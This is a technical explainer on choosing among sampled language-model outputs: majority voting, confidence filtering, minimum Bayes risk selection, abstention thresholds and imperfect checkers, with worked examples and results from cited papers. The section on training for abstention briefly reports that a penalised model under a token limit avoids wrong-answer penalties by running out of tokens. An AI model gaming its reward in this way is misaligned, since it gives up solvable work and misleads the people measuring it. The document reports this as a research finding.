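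Weights rarely change the result because they have to overcome the difference in votes. If A leads B by 49 votes to 40, B wins only if its chains' average weight is more than 22% higher than A's.

The weights must also favour the right chains within a single question. Bahuguna measured Qwen's confidence in its option letter as the difference in log-probability between that letter and the next best one. Across all questions, 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones passed a high confidence threshold, so the measure has some value. But among samples for the same question, correct ones were no more likely to pass than incorrect ones. Samples that disagreed with the winning answer were typically extremely confident too, with odds of hundreds of millions to one in favour of their chosen letter. When it writes the letter, Qwen is usually only restating the answer its chain has already reached,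 right or wrong.

Other measures may do better. Bahuguna points out that Taubenfeld and colleagues, who drew the same distinction in 2025, found that every signal they tested had some ability to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. What a signal means can also depend on whether the model's reasoning is on. In a selector that Althoubi fitted to six signals, the answer's log-probability had a positive weight for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and a negative one with reasoning on.

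The best-known positive result is DeepConf, from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It measures confidence at each token of a chain as the average negative log-probability of the k most likely next tokens. This average is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities. DeepConf averages these values over part of the chain, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident stretches, on the theory that one bad passage can ruin an otherwise fluent argument. It then keeps only the most confident 10% or 90% of chains and takes a weighted vote among them.

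Fu and colleagues tested it with 512 chains per problem on three open-weight reasoning models. Weighting by average confidence without discarding any chains changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in each of the fourteen combinations of model and benchmark, which is consistent with Althoubi's null result. The gains came from discarding chains. The table compares the plain vote with a weighted vote among the 10% of chains that were most confident near the end.

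| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Accuracy rose in eleven of the fourteen combinations and fell in three, with an average gain of about 2.3 points. Discarding 90% of the chains can change the result in ways that weighting can't, because the most common answer among confident chains may differ from the most common answer overall. This can raise the maximum accuracy, but it can also lower it if the model is most confident in its mistakes. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses with GPT-OSS-120B to such misplaced confidence and recommend keeping 90% of the chains as the safer setting.

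The size of the gains is uncertain. HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems in this test, so the jump of 14.3 points amounts to about four problems. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 repeated draws, which removes most of the chance variation from sampling the chains but not from the choice of problems. The filter also needs a large pool of chains. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tried similar measures with 128 chains per problem and found that they hardly changed the vote, except when the filter kept only 10% of the chains (about 13), and the results were weaker than in the original study. There is reasonable evidence that filtering can help a system that can generate hundreds of chains and has checked the filter on its own model, but little evidence that weighting alone helps.

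Confidence and agreement are more dependable for saving computation. A version of DeepConf abandons the least promising chains early and stops sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agrees. In its conservative setting, it used 19% to 59% fewer tokens than a full vote, and accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. Ding found that stopping at a consensus used 60% fewer samples with no more errors. Bahuguna's version accepts the winner among eight samples if at least 75% agree and otherwise draws all 64. It was almost exactly as accurate as always drawing 64 and used about two-thirds of the samples. These methods can save computation even if agreement doesn't indicate correctness, because they only have to predict what the full vote would return.

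### Which errors a vote removes

The table shows how a vote performs in the running example when it breaks ties at random. "Merged" means the program counts A1 and A2 as one answer.

| N | Exact wordings: chance of B | Exact wordings: mean true value | Merged: chance of B | Merged: chance of D | Merged: mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.19 | 40% | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.06 | 41% | 0.2% | 0.21 |
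| 100 | 95% | −0.91 | 17% | 0.0% | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 100% | −1.00 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

The vote almost never returns D, the rare harmful answer. In 100 samples, D appears about once on average, while the answers it would have to outnumber each appear 40 or more times. Best-of-100 returns D 63% of the time. Even with four samples, the vote returns D less often than a single sample does, and most of the remaining risk comes from cases where all four samples differ and D wins the random tie-break. With four samples, the CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is about −1.3 for a merged vote and −8.1 for best-of-4.

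The same mechanism removes C, the rare excellent answer, because voting doesn't distinguish excellent outliers from dangerous ones. The vote's mean value therefore never exceeds 1 in this example, however many samples it uses. With four samples it averages 0.21, while best-of-4 averages 0.85. Voting is much better suited to problems with one correct answer, where an unusual answer is usually a bad sign, than to tasks where the aim is an exceptional result.

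A large vote avoids B, the common error, only if the correct answer is more common than B. Suppose the model gave B 50% of the time and the correct answer 39%, a shift of only ten points. A single random sample would then have a mean value of −0.01, about the same as abstaining, while a large vote would return B every time, for a mean of −1. The user couldn't detect this from the winner's share, which would be 50%, compared with 49% when the vote converges on the correct answer. Returning nothing when the winner's share is low wouldn't separate the two cases either. The vote also doesn't account for how bad an answer is, so if a harmful answer were the most common one, a larger vote would return it more reliably.

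Adding other models to the vote helps only if they make different mistakes. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, about twice as often as expected by chance. All four models got six questions wrong, though at least one of these may have a wrong answer key. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine different judge models whose errors were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

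## Minimum Bayes risk selection

Voting counts matching answers, so it is of little use when every candidate is a different translation, summary or letter. Minimum Bayes risk selection (MBR) replaces the yes-or-no match with a graded measure of similarity and returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others. It needs only a function that compares two texts, not a final answer to extract or a scorer that can judge a text on its own.

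### From expected utility to an average over samples

The rule comes from decision theory, which tells someone facing uncertainty to pick the action with the highest expected utility. Here the action is an output h, and the uncertainty is about the ideal answer y. A utility function u(h, y) measures how good h would be if y were the ideal answer, for instance how closely a translation matches a professional translator's version. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, write the target as

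$$h^* = \arg\max_h\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{human}}}[u(h,y)],$$

where P_human is the distribution of answers that people would give. Nobody knows this distribution, so MBR makes two substitutions. It uses the model's own distribution in place of P_human, and an average over N samples in place of the expectation. Candidate y_i then gets the score

$$\bar u(y_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_j),$$

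and the rule returns the candidate with the highest score. The same samples serve both as candidates and as stand-ins for the missing reference answers. (The sum can include a candidate's comparison with itself. This doesn't affect the choice if every text gets the same score against itself.)

Shankar Kumar and William Byrne applied the rule to statistical machine translation in 2004. Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued for it in neural translation in 2020, when the standard method was to search for the most probable output. In their view, this output is often inadequate even when the model's distribution is good as a whole. A sentence has so many acceptable translations that even the most probable one may have a tiny probability, and MBR takes into account what the other translations have in common with it.

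The main cost is the number of comparisons. Best-of-N scores each candidate once, while MBR compares every candidate with every other, which takes 870 comparisons for 30 candidates and 16,256 for 128. (A symmetric utility halves these numbers.)

The utilities that need the least computation, such as ROUGE and chrF, count the words or character sequences that two texts share. BERTScore compares the texts token by token using a language model's internal representations, so it can match synonyms. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings, and COMET and MetricX are designed for translation. Using a language model to judge the two texts takes the most computation.

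Majority voting is the special case of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection in which the utility is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise. A candidate's score is then the share of samples that give the same answer, so the rule selects the most common answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) give a short proof in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*. They credit *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) with showing that self-consistency belongs to the MBR family.

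### The running example, and how to break it

Suppose A1 and A2 have a similarity of 1, each has a similarity of 0.5 to the excellent answer C, every output has a similarity of 1 to itself, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. With the example's probabilities, A1 scores 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.54, and so does A2. B scores 0.40, C scores 0.345 and D scores 0.01. The rule returns A1 or A2, worth +1, and so selects neither the best output nor the worst.

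MBR never selects C from a large pool, but C makes MBR more likely to select the right answer. Its partial similarity to A1 and A2 increases their lead over B from 9 percentage points in a merged vote to 14 under MBR. With 100 samples, MBR therefore returns B on about 7% of runs, compared with 17% for the vote.

All of this depends on the similarity scores. The table shows what happens when they change and the probabilities stay the same.

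| Similarity scores | A1 | A2 | B | C | D | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.01 | A1 or A2 |
| A1 and A2 have 0 with each other | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.01 | B |
| B has 0.9 with A1, A2 and C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.01 | B |
| D has 0.7 with every other output | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.70 | D |

In the second row, the metric gives a paraphrase too low a similarity score. A1 would win again if its similarity to A2 were above about 0.42. In the third row, the common error is worded so much like the right answers that it gets most of their support as well as its own.

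The last row is the most worrying for safety. A vote almost never returns D because D is rare, but under MBR, D's score also rises with its similarity to other outputs. For example, samples answering a medical question might recommend different drugs, while D recommends taking all of them together. D would resemble every other answer and could be the only dangerous one. With 100 candidates and the similarities in the last row, MBR returns D on about 63% of runs, as often as best-of-100.

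### The word "risk" in the name

Bayes risk is expected loss. If the loss is defined as 1 minus the utility, minimising Bayes risk is the same as maximising average similarity. The rule is therefore risk-neutral and gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.6 to every sample, and another has a similarity of 1 to 65% of the samples and 0 to the rest. MBR picks the second because its average is 0.65, but a rule based on the worst 5% of cases would pick the first.

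MBR also takes the expectation under the model's own distribution, so it counts the model's misconceptions as evidence. If B has 50% and A1 and A2 have a combined 39%, as in the case where a large vote fails, B would score 0.50 and the right answers 0.44, so MBR would fail too. D's true value of −10 doesn't enter the calculation, because the utility measures only how similar two texts are.

### What more samples can achieve

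Ichihara and colleagues define regret as the gap between the best possible output and the returned one, in average utility measured against human answers. For n samples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \frac{36\sqrt{d\log d}}{n} \;+\; 2\,W(P_{\text{human}},P_{\text{model}}).$$

The first two terms come from using a finite sample. For large n the 1/√n term dominates, so halving the sampling error takes about four times as many samples. W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest average change needed to turn the model's answers into human ones. It doesn't depend on n, so more samples don't reduce the error that comes from the model answering differently from people. An error in the utility function adds another term that more samples don't remove.

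The proof assumes that the utility is an inner product of two d-dimensional embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the texts. This covers a form of BERTScore but not COMET or MetricX. The constants are also too large for the bound to be informative at ordinary pool sizes. Utilities in this setting can't exceed 1, but with d = 768, a common embedding size, and δ = 0.05, the first two terms add up to more than 1 until n is nearly 3,000. Ichihara and colleagues use d = 4 in their simulations and say that they haven't shown the bound to be tight. The theorem is useful mainly for separating the errors that sampling can fix from those it can't.

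Even an output with zero regret is only the one most similar, on average, to what people would write. That is probably what the user wants from a routine translation, but it may well not be what they want from a research idea.

### A language model as the utility

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested MBR on open-ended requests, with a language model as the judge. Their main judge, Prometheus-2-7B, scores a candidate from 1 to 5, given the prompt, a rubric and a reference answer. It can also score without the reference, so it can be used for either MBR or best-of-N.

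They drew 30 candidates per prompt from five Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o evaluated the selected outputs on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's answers, and MT-Bench gives a score from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change relative to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

| Rule | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points) | MT-Bench |
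|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with a text-embedding model | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Beam search (approximately the most probable output) | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Longest candidate | −3.51 | −0.04 |

Wu and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparison with five more judges, and MBR beat best-of-N in all 30 combinations of judge and model. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the average gain was 0.41 for MBR and 0.06 for best-of-N.

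The paper offers two explanations. Judges may be more accurate when they have a reference to compare with, even an imperfect one, and averaging over many references may smooth out individual mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because best-of-N used one judgement per candidate and MBR used about 30. With a scale of only 1 to 5, many candidates probably tied for first place under best-of-N. A fairer comparison would have averaged 30 reference-free judgements of each candidate. The main results also leave out ordinary reward models, which can't use a reference, so they don't show that MBR beats best-of-N with a strong reward model.

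Llama-2-70B improved with more samples only up to about 20 candidates. Across the five models, gains were larger on writing tasks than on mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suspect that good candidates are rarer in mathematics and coding, and harder for judges to identify. The main experiments used a low sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes rare outputs even rarer, so we can learn very little from the averages about outputs like D.

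MBR's extra computation can be done during training instead of at each use. Wu and colleagues used MBR to pick the best and worst of 12 candidates per prompt, then trained the model to prefer the best. After three rounds, a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model reached a 15.3% win rate on AlpacaEval with a single greedy output. Before this training, it scored 8.24%, or 13.6% with MBR on every prompt.

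### When the winner only suits the metric

MBR selects the candidate that a metric scores best, so it can exploit the metric's errors just as best-of-N exploits a reward model's. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag call this metric bias in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). They drew 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many different metrics. MBR with MetricX reduced MetricX's own error score from 1.58 for greedy decoding to 0.66.

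Human raters, however, generally found MBR with a single metric no better than greedy decoding, and significantly worse for some language pairs. They marked the errors in translations of 400 text segments for each of six language pairs. The table gives average error scores by type of text, where lower is better. The ensemble ranks the candidates separately by several metrics, both neural and word-matching, and picks the one with the best average rank.

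| Text | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | MBR with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English–German user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media posts | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

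On Chinese–English user reviews, selecting with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one case, the source said that a seller hadn't shipped an item yet, but MetricX and XCOMET-XXL each selected a fluent translation that said the item was out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that a metric like MetricX, which compares a candidate with other samples but not with the source text, will favour a fluent mistake if enough samples contain it, as in the third row of the similarity table.

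Evaluating with a different metric doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Raters judged translations selected with a reference-free version of MetricX to be worse than greedy ones, but six automatic metrics, most of them from another family, scored the selected translations higher. Selecting with a reference-free metric is best-of-N, so both best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk selection have this weakness. The same concern applies to the instruction-following results, where one language model selected the outputs and another evaluated them, although Wu and colleagues report a human study that supports their evaluation.

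The ensemble was significantly better than greedy decoding overall and had the best human scores in five of the six language pairs. That makes sense if metrics have different biases, but averaging would not remove a bias they all share. Earlier human evaluations had favoured MBR with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think it used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that newer models write fluently without it, so the loss of accuracy now matters more. They used only one rater per translation, and Gemini 1.0 Pro is now an old model.

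### Several kinds of good answer

Translations of the same sentence tend to be similar, but good answers to an open-ended request can have little in common. Eikema and colleagues give the example of a customer whose router keeps disconnecting. The model must write either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR with BLEURT picks a muddled response that mixes the two, because it is fairly similar to both the steps and the emails.

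To measure how often something like this happens, they had OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter open model, answer 3,000 prompts in several deliberately different ways. For some prompts, it wrote 25 versions each of a sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table. For others, it varied the emotion or purpose of a conversational reply. The output that MBR chose from the whole pool was also its choice among outputs of the same kind in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT.

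A miss may still be a good answer, since the second-best list may be nearly as good as the best. But a miss means that paragraphs and tables influenced which list was selected.

Eikema and colleagues propose three repairs:

- A cut-off replaces every similarity below a threshold with a small constant or zero, so distant outputs can't add up to a large score. With a threshold of 0.75, D in the last row of the similarity table would fall from 0.70 to 0.01.
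- Clustering sorts the candidates into groups and applies MBR only within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings multiply each similarity by a second one, which measures whether two outputs are of the same kind.

On the constructed prompts, clustering and structure embeddings raised the share of matching choices by 28 to 39 percentage points, and the cut-off raised it by 6 to 12. Results on ordinary benchmarks were mixed. The cut-off raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0% on single-turn MT-Bench, but lowered it from 71.3% to 70.0% on multi-turn conversations. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the single-turn gain amounts to 11 questions, and Prometheus was the only evaluator. Eikema and colleagues also checked whether gains were larger on prompts with more varied answers and found no clear trend, which leaves some doubt about whether the repairs work for the intended reason.

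With clustering, MBR also behaves partly like a majority vote, since the largest group wins regardless of quality. If most samples are based on the same misreading of the request, MBR will return the most typical of them.

### Averaging over several models

Training produces one set of weights, but many others would fit the training data about equally well. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, 2025) therefore average the utility over several models as well as several samples. They draw the models from an approximate probability distribution over weights, or train several independently. The simplest version pools all the models' outputs and runs MBR as usual. This can help when only some of the models make a particular mistake.

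Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection with one fine-tuned Gemma-2B model scored 76.60 on COMET for English–German translation. With the same number of comparisons, using four models drawn from the distribution over its weights raised the score to 77.42, and using four independently trained models raised it to 77.94. For small translation models trained from scratch, using independent training runs helped consistently, but drawing several models from a single run did not. Gains were larger when the models' outputs were more diverse.

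The method can also choose among outputs from unrelated models, because it only needs their outputs. On a German–English test, pooling ten outputs from each of three language models raised the COMET score to 83.06, from an average of 80.24 for a single model. But the pool required three times as many outputs and 900 comparisons instead of 100, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

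### Composing an answer instead of choosing one

Tomov and colleagues drop the requirement that the answer be one of the samples. They convert each output into a simpler object, such as a set of items or a graph of facts, and compute the object with the lowest expected loss. For a numerical rating, this is the mean of the samples if the loss is squared error and the median if it is absolute error. For a question with several correct answers, if the loss is the number of items wrongly included or omitted, it is the set of items that appear in at least half of the samples.

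A composed answer can be correct even when no sample is, so generation coverage no longer limits the result. If three samples are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, the composed answer is {a, b, c}. This could be the complete answer that every sample missed, or it could be invalid, for instance if the question asked for exactly two items.

In tests with four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and 20 samples per prompt, composed sets were closer to the reference than the best sample MBR could select. The average number of wrong or missing items fell from 0.838 to 0.729 for Gemma-3-4B and from 0.551 to 0.525 for Qwen3-30B. The gains almost disappeared under F1, another measure of overlap, with Qwen3-30B rising only from 0.695 to 0.698. On questions with a single answer, the method reduces to a vote. For translation, the method produces a point in an embedding space instead of a sentence, so Tomov and colleagues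 had to compute COMET on the nearest sample, and the score showed no real improvement.

### Expected utility as a signal to abstain

If no item appears in half of the samples, the composed set is empty, which amounts to an abstention. More generally, a low score for the winning candidate means the samples have little in common, and a system could decline to answer when this happens.

Daheim and colleagues tested the idea on German–English translation with small models. They ranked the source sentences by expected utility and evaluated only the top part. Quality rose as they kept fewer sentences, even when all samples came from a single model. The average similarity among all candidates was a slightly better signal than the selected candidate's own score. But when beam search supplied the candidates, the signal from a single model failed completely. Beam search tends to produce near-copies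 of one text, which resemble each other whether or not the translation is good. In tests by Tomov and colleagues, Bayes risk predicted answer quality better than existing uncertainty measures on four of five types of task. On the fifth, questions with a single answer, it was only competitive with them.

There is a logical reason to take a high Bayes risk seriously. If y* is the one correct answer and d is the loss, then

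$$\min_h \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{model}}}[d(h,y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{model}}}[d(y^*,y)],$$

simply because the minimum over all answers can't exceed the value for one of them. When the left side is large, the model's outputs must be far from the truth on average. A small left side guarantees nothing, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a Bayes risk of zero. In the similarity table, the risk is 0.46 in the first row, where the rule returns a right answer, and 0.07 in the third, where it returns the common error. A system that abstained whenever the risk was above 0.3 would withhold the right answer and give the wrong one.

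## Abstaining when no candidate passes a threshold

A threshold on Bayes risk, or on any other score, is arbitrary until someone specifies how bad a wrong answer is. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out how the threshold depends on this in papers from 1957 and 1970.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer gains g, a wrong one loses l, and no answer scores 0. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it is worth pg − (1−p)l on average. This is more than 0 exactly when

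$$p > \frac{l}{l+g}.$$

If a right answer gains as much as an error loses, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If an error loses nine times as much as a right answer gains, the cut-off is 90%. When errors differ in severity, the system should likewise answer if the expected value is above 0. For example, it should return a candidate that could only be A1 (worth +1) or D (worth −10) if the probability of A1 is above 10/11, about 91%.

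Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". The loss and the cut-off are therefore both 0, and guessing can never lower a model's score. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such grading encourages models to keep guessing. They propose that a test should state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points for a target of 90%. This uses Chow's rule in reverse, choosing the penalty to produce the desired cut-off, since with g = 1 that deduction makes t the break-even probability.

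The same break-even point appears in training. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) show that when a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ and no answer 0, reinforcement learning favours not answering a problem whenever fewer than λ/(1+λ) of the model's submitted answers to it are right. A weak model is below that level on many hard problems, and under a token limit it can avoid the penalty by running out of tokens. They gave Qwen3-8B about 4,000 tokens per problem on DAPO, a set of mathematics problems. Compared with training on correctness alone, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 18.9% to 10.2% of problems, but it also reduced right answers from 41.4% to 29.4% and raised the share of attempts that ran out of tokens from 36.1% to 58.2%.

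### Selective risk against answer rate

A lower cut-off raises the answer rate and usually the selective risk too. El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed this trade-off in 2010. The risk–coverage curve shows it by plotting selective risk against answer rate for every possible cut-off. For example, if a model faces 100 questions and is right on 95% of the 60 it is most confident about, 70% of the next 20 and 40% of the last 20, its selective risk is 5% when it answers only the first 60 and 21% when it answers all 100.

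| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Total value if l = g = 1 | Total value if l = 4, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 | 57 | 3 | 5.0% | 54 | 45 |
| First 80 | 71 | 9 | 11.3% | 62 | 35 |
| All 100 | 79 | 21 | 21.0% | 58 | −5 |

Chow's rule picks the best row in both cases. Under this rule, the system answers the next group of questions only if it would be right often enough for the expected gain to outweigh the expected loss. A limit on selective risk is a different requirement, because it applies to the average of all the answers given. With a limit of 15%, the system could answer the first 80 questions and six of the hardest 20, because the low error rate on the easy questions keeps the average within the limit, even though each of those six answers loses value on average when l = g.

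Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that any single score for an abstaining system must assign a value to abstention, and that common scores do so implicitly. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while the share of all questions answered wrongly counts it as a success, so a system can improve the second score by withholding answers at random. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors per question asked and the second gives far more right answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

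Zhang and colleagues therefore compare selective risk at equal answer rates, or the area under the whole curve.

### Cut-offs on the score and on agreement

On single samples from the running example, a score cut-off of 0.65 works very well. It removes B, and D makes up 1 in 60 of the answers that pass. Stricter cut-offs are worse. At 0.8 only C and D pass, and 1 in 11 of those answers is D. At 0.9 only D passes, so every answer the system gives is harmful. A stricter cut-off helps only if errors get rarer as scores rise, and this scorer's worst mistake is giving D the highest score.

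A threshold on agreement easily excludes D. Suppose at least half the samples must share a meaning. The correct answer has 49% of the samples when A1 and A2 are merged, and B has 40%, so with a very large pool the system rejects both and returns nothing, forgoing a correct answer worth +1. In a pool of 100, the correct answer still reaches the threshold by chance on about 46% of runs, and B on about 3%. A threshold of 45% would accept the correct answer, but it would also accept B if the model gave B half the time.

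Chow's rule requires the probability that an answer is right, which neither a score of 0.8 nor a vote share of 49% provides. To estimate that probability from the vote share, a developer can collect labelled prompts on which the winner had about half the votes and count how often it was right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* treats finding an informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate operations. A common calibration method fits an S-shaped curve that maps scores to probabilities. Because the curve always rises, it doesn't change the ranking, and D would still rank first.

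*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds that when a system can abstain partway through its reasoning, the estimate has to be accurate at the moment when the system would abstain. Good average calibration across all other moments is not enough.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared six confidence scores on eight datasets, using open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Agreement among ten samples was the best score for ranking right outputs above wrong ones on seven of the datasets, though its AUROC ranged from 0.82 on TriviaQA (factual questions) to only 0.60 on science questions from MMLU. A score based on the margin between token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.62 on those seven, but it was the best on the eighth, which tested extracting data into a fixed format, with 0.82. The comparison included no reward models, so it doesn't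 show whether agreement beats a good scorer.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage for agreement in meaning over token probabilities on three factual benchmarks, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the answers withheld based on average token probability, 59% were wrong. With semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across samples, the figure was 85% at the same answer rates. Both figures are high partly because these models get many of the questions wrong.

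### More candidates, more false acceptances

A developer may well choose a cut-off by testing single samples and then use it on a pool. Suppose each sample has probability f of being bad and still passing. The probability that at least one such candidate is among N is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

For D, f is 1%. The table shows results for the running example when best-of-N returns its winner only if that answer scores at least 0.8.

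| N | Answer rate | Chance of returning D | D's share of the answers given | Mean true value per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 37.3% | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 68.8% | 9.6% | 13.9% | 0.23 |
| 30 | 97.0% | 26.0% | 26.8% | −1.18 |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 63.4% | −5.61 |

A single sample that passes is worth 0.91 on average, so by Chow's reasoning it should be released. With the same scorer and cut-off, a winner that passes from a pool of 30 is worth −1.22, so it should be withheld. With a hundred candidates, the cut-off has almost no effect, because at least one nearly always passes.

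The developer therefore has to calibrate the whole procedure, including N. For each labelled prompt, the developer draws N candidates, applies the selection rule, and records the selected candidate's score and whether it was correct. The developer uses these records to set the cut-off, and has to collect new ones if N later changes.

Selection can even make an output's stated confidence less reliable. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves, under fairly narrow assumptions, that best-of-N damages calibration even with a noiseless scorer if the scorer never ranks a less confident output above a more confident one when both exceed a required level of confidence.

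Many systems use a checker that only accepts or rejects, such as a set of unit tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates and abstains if there are none. Let p be the probability that a sample is right, and let the checker accept a right sample with probability τ and a wrong one with probability φ. Then a = τp is the chance that a sample is right and accepted, s = τp + φ(1−p) is the chance that it is accepted at all, and the system returns a right answer with probability

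$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The fraction a/s is the share of accepted samples that are right. A larger N raises only the chance that the checker accepts at least one sample, so the selective risk on any one prompt stays at 1 − a/s.

When prompts differ in difficulty, selective risk rises with N. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with p = 0.8, and the model can never solve the other half. Let τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.05.

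| N | Answer rate | Right answers, share of all prompts | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 36% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 70% | 49% | 29.6% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 49% | 50.5% |

After ten candidates, the system has answered almost every easy prompt. Further samples only give the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer to an impossible prompt.

### Imperfect checkers in practice

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to wrong answers that pass the checker, at a time when many researchers hoped repeated sampling would let weak models match strong ones. They used the unit tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker and judged correctness by much larger hidden test sets. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests and fail the hidden ones. For some of these models,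 even the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could bring them up to its accuracy.

They then assigned each accepted wrong program a penalty of zero to eight times the benefit of a correct one, and let models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families make up to 200 attempts. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it could be zero for a weak model when the penalty was high.

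The example with easy and impossible prompts shows why. Of the answers that the checker accepts on the first attempt, 92% are right. A larger share of the prompts that need a second attempt are impossible, so only 79% of the answers accepted then are right. The figure drops to 53% on the third attempt and 25% on the fourth. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, Chow's cut-off is 50% and the system should stop after three attempts. If the harm is four times the good, the system should stop after one attempt, and if it is more than twelve times the good, the system should make no attempts.

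The models in that study are old, but later work has found the same problem elsewhere. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual checks of mathematical solutions. Automatic grading gave higher accuracy than manual checking at every N, so drawing more samples did not remove the false positives.

Iyengar tested the formula on public data from 26 models and six kinds of checker, and confirmed that false acceptance depends on the model that writes the answers. The two papers define "false positive rate" differently, so their results can look contradictory. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar means the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, which is higher for strong models. These results can both be true because a strong model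 makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more plausible.

Asking the checker again may not help either. About a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar shows that, for a large pool of answers to a given prompt, taking the majority of several verdicts lowers the share of accepted answers that are right whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. For example, the share falls if acceptance of right answers rises from 80% to 90% while acceptance of wrong ones rises from 30% to 35%. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

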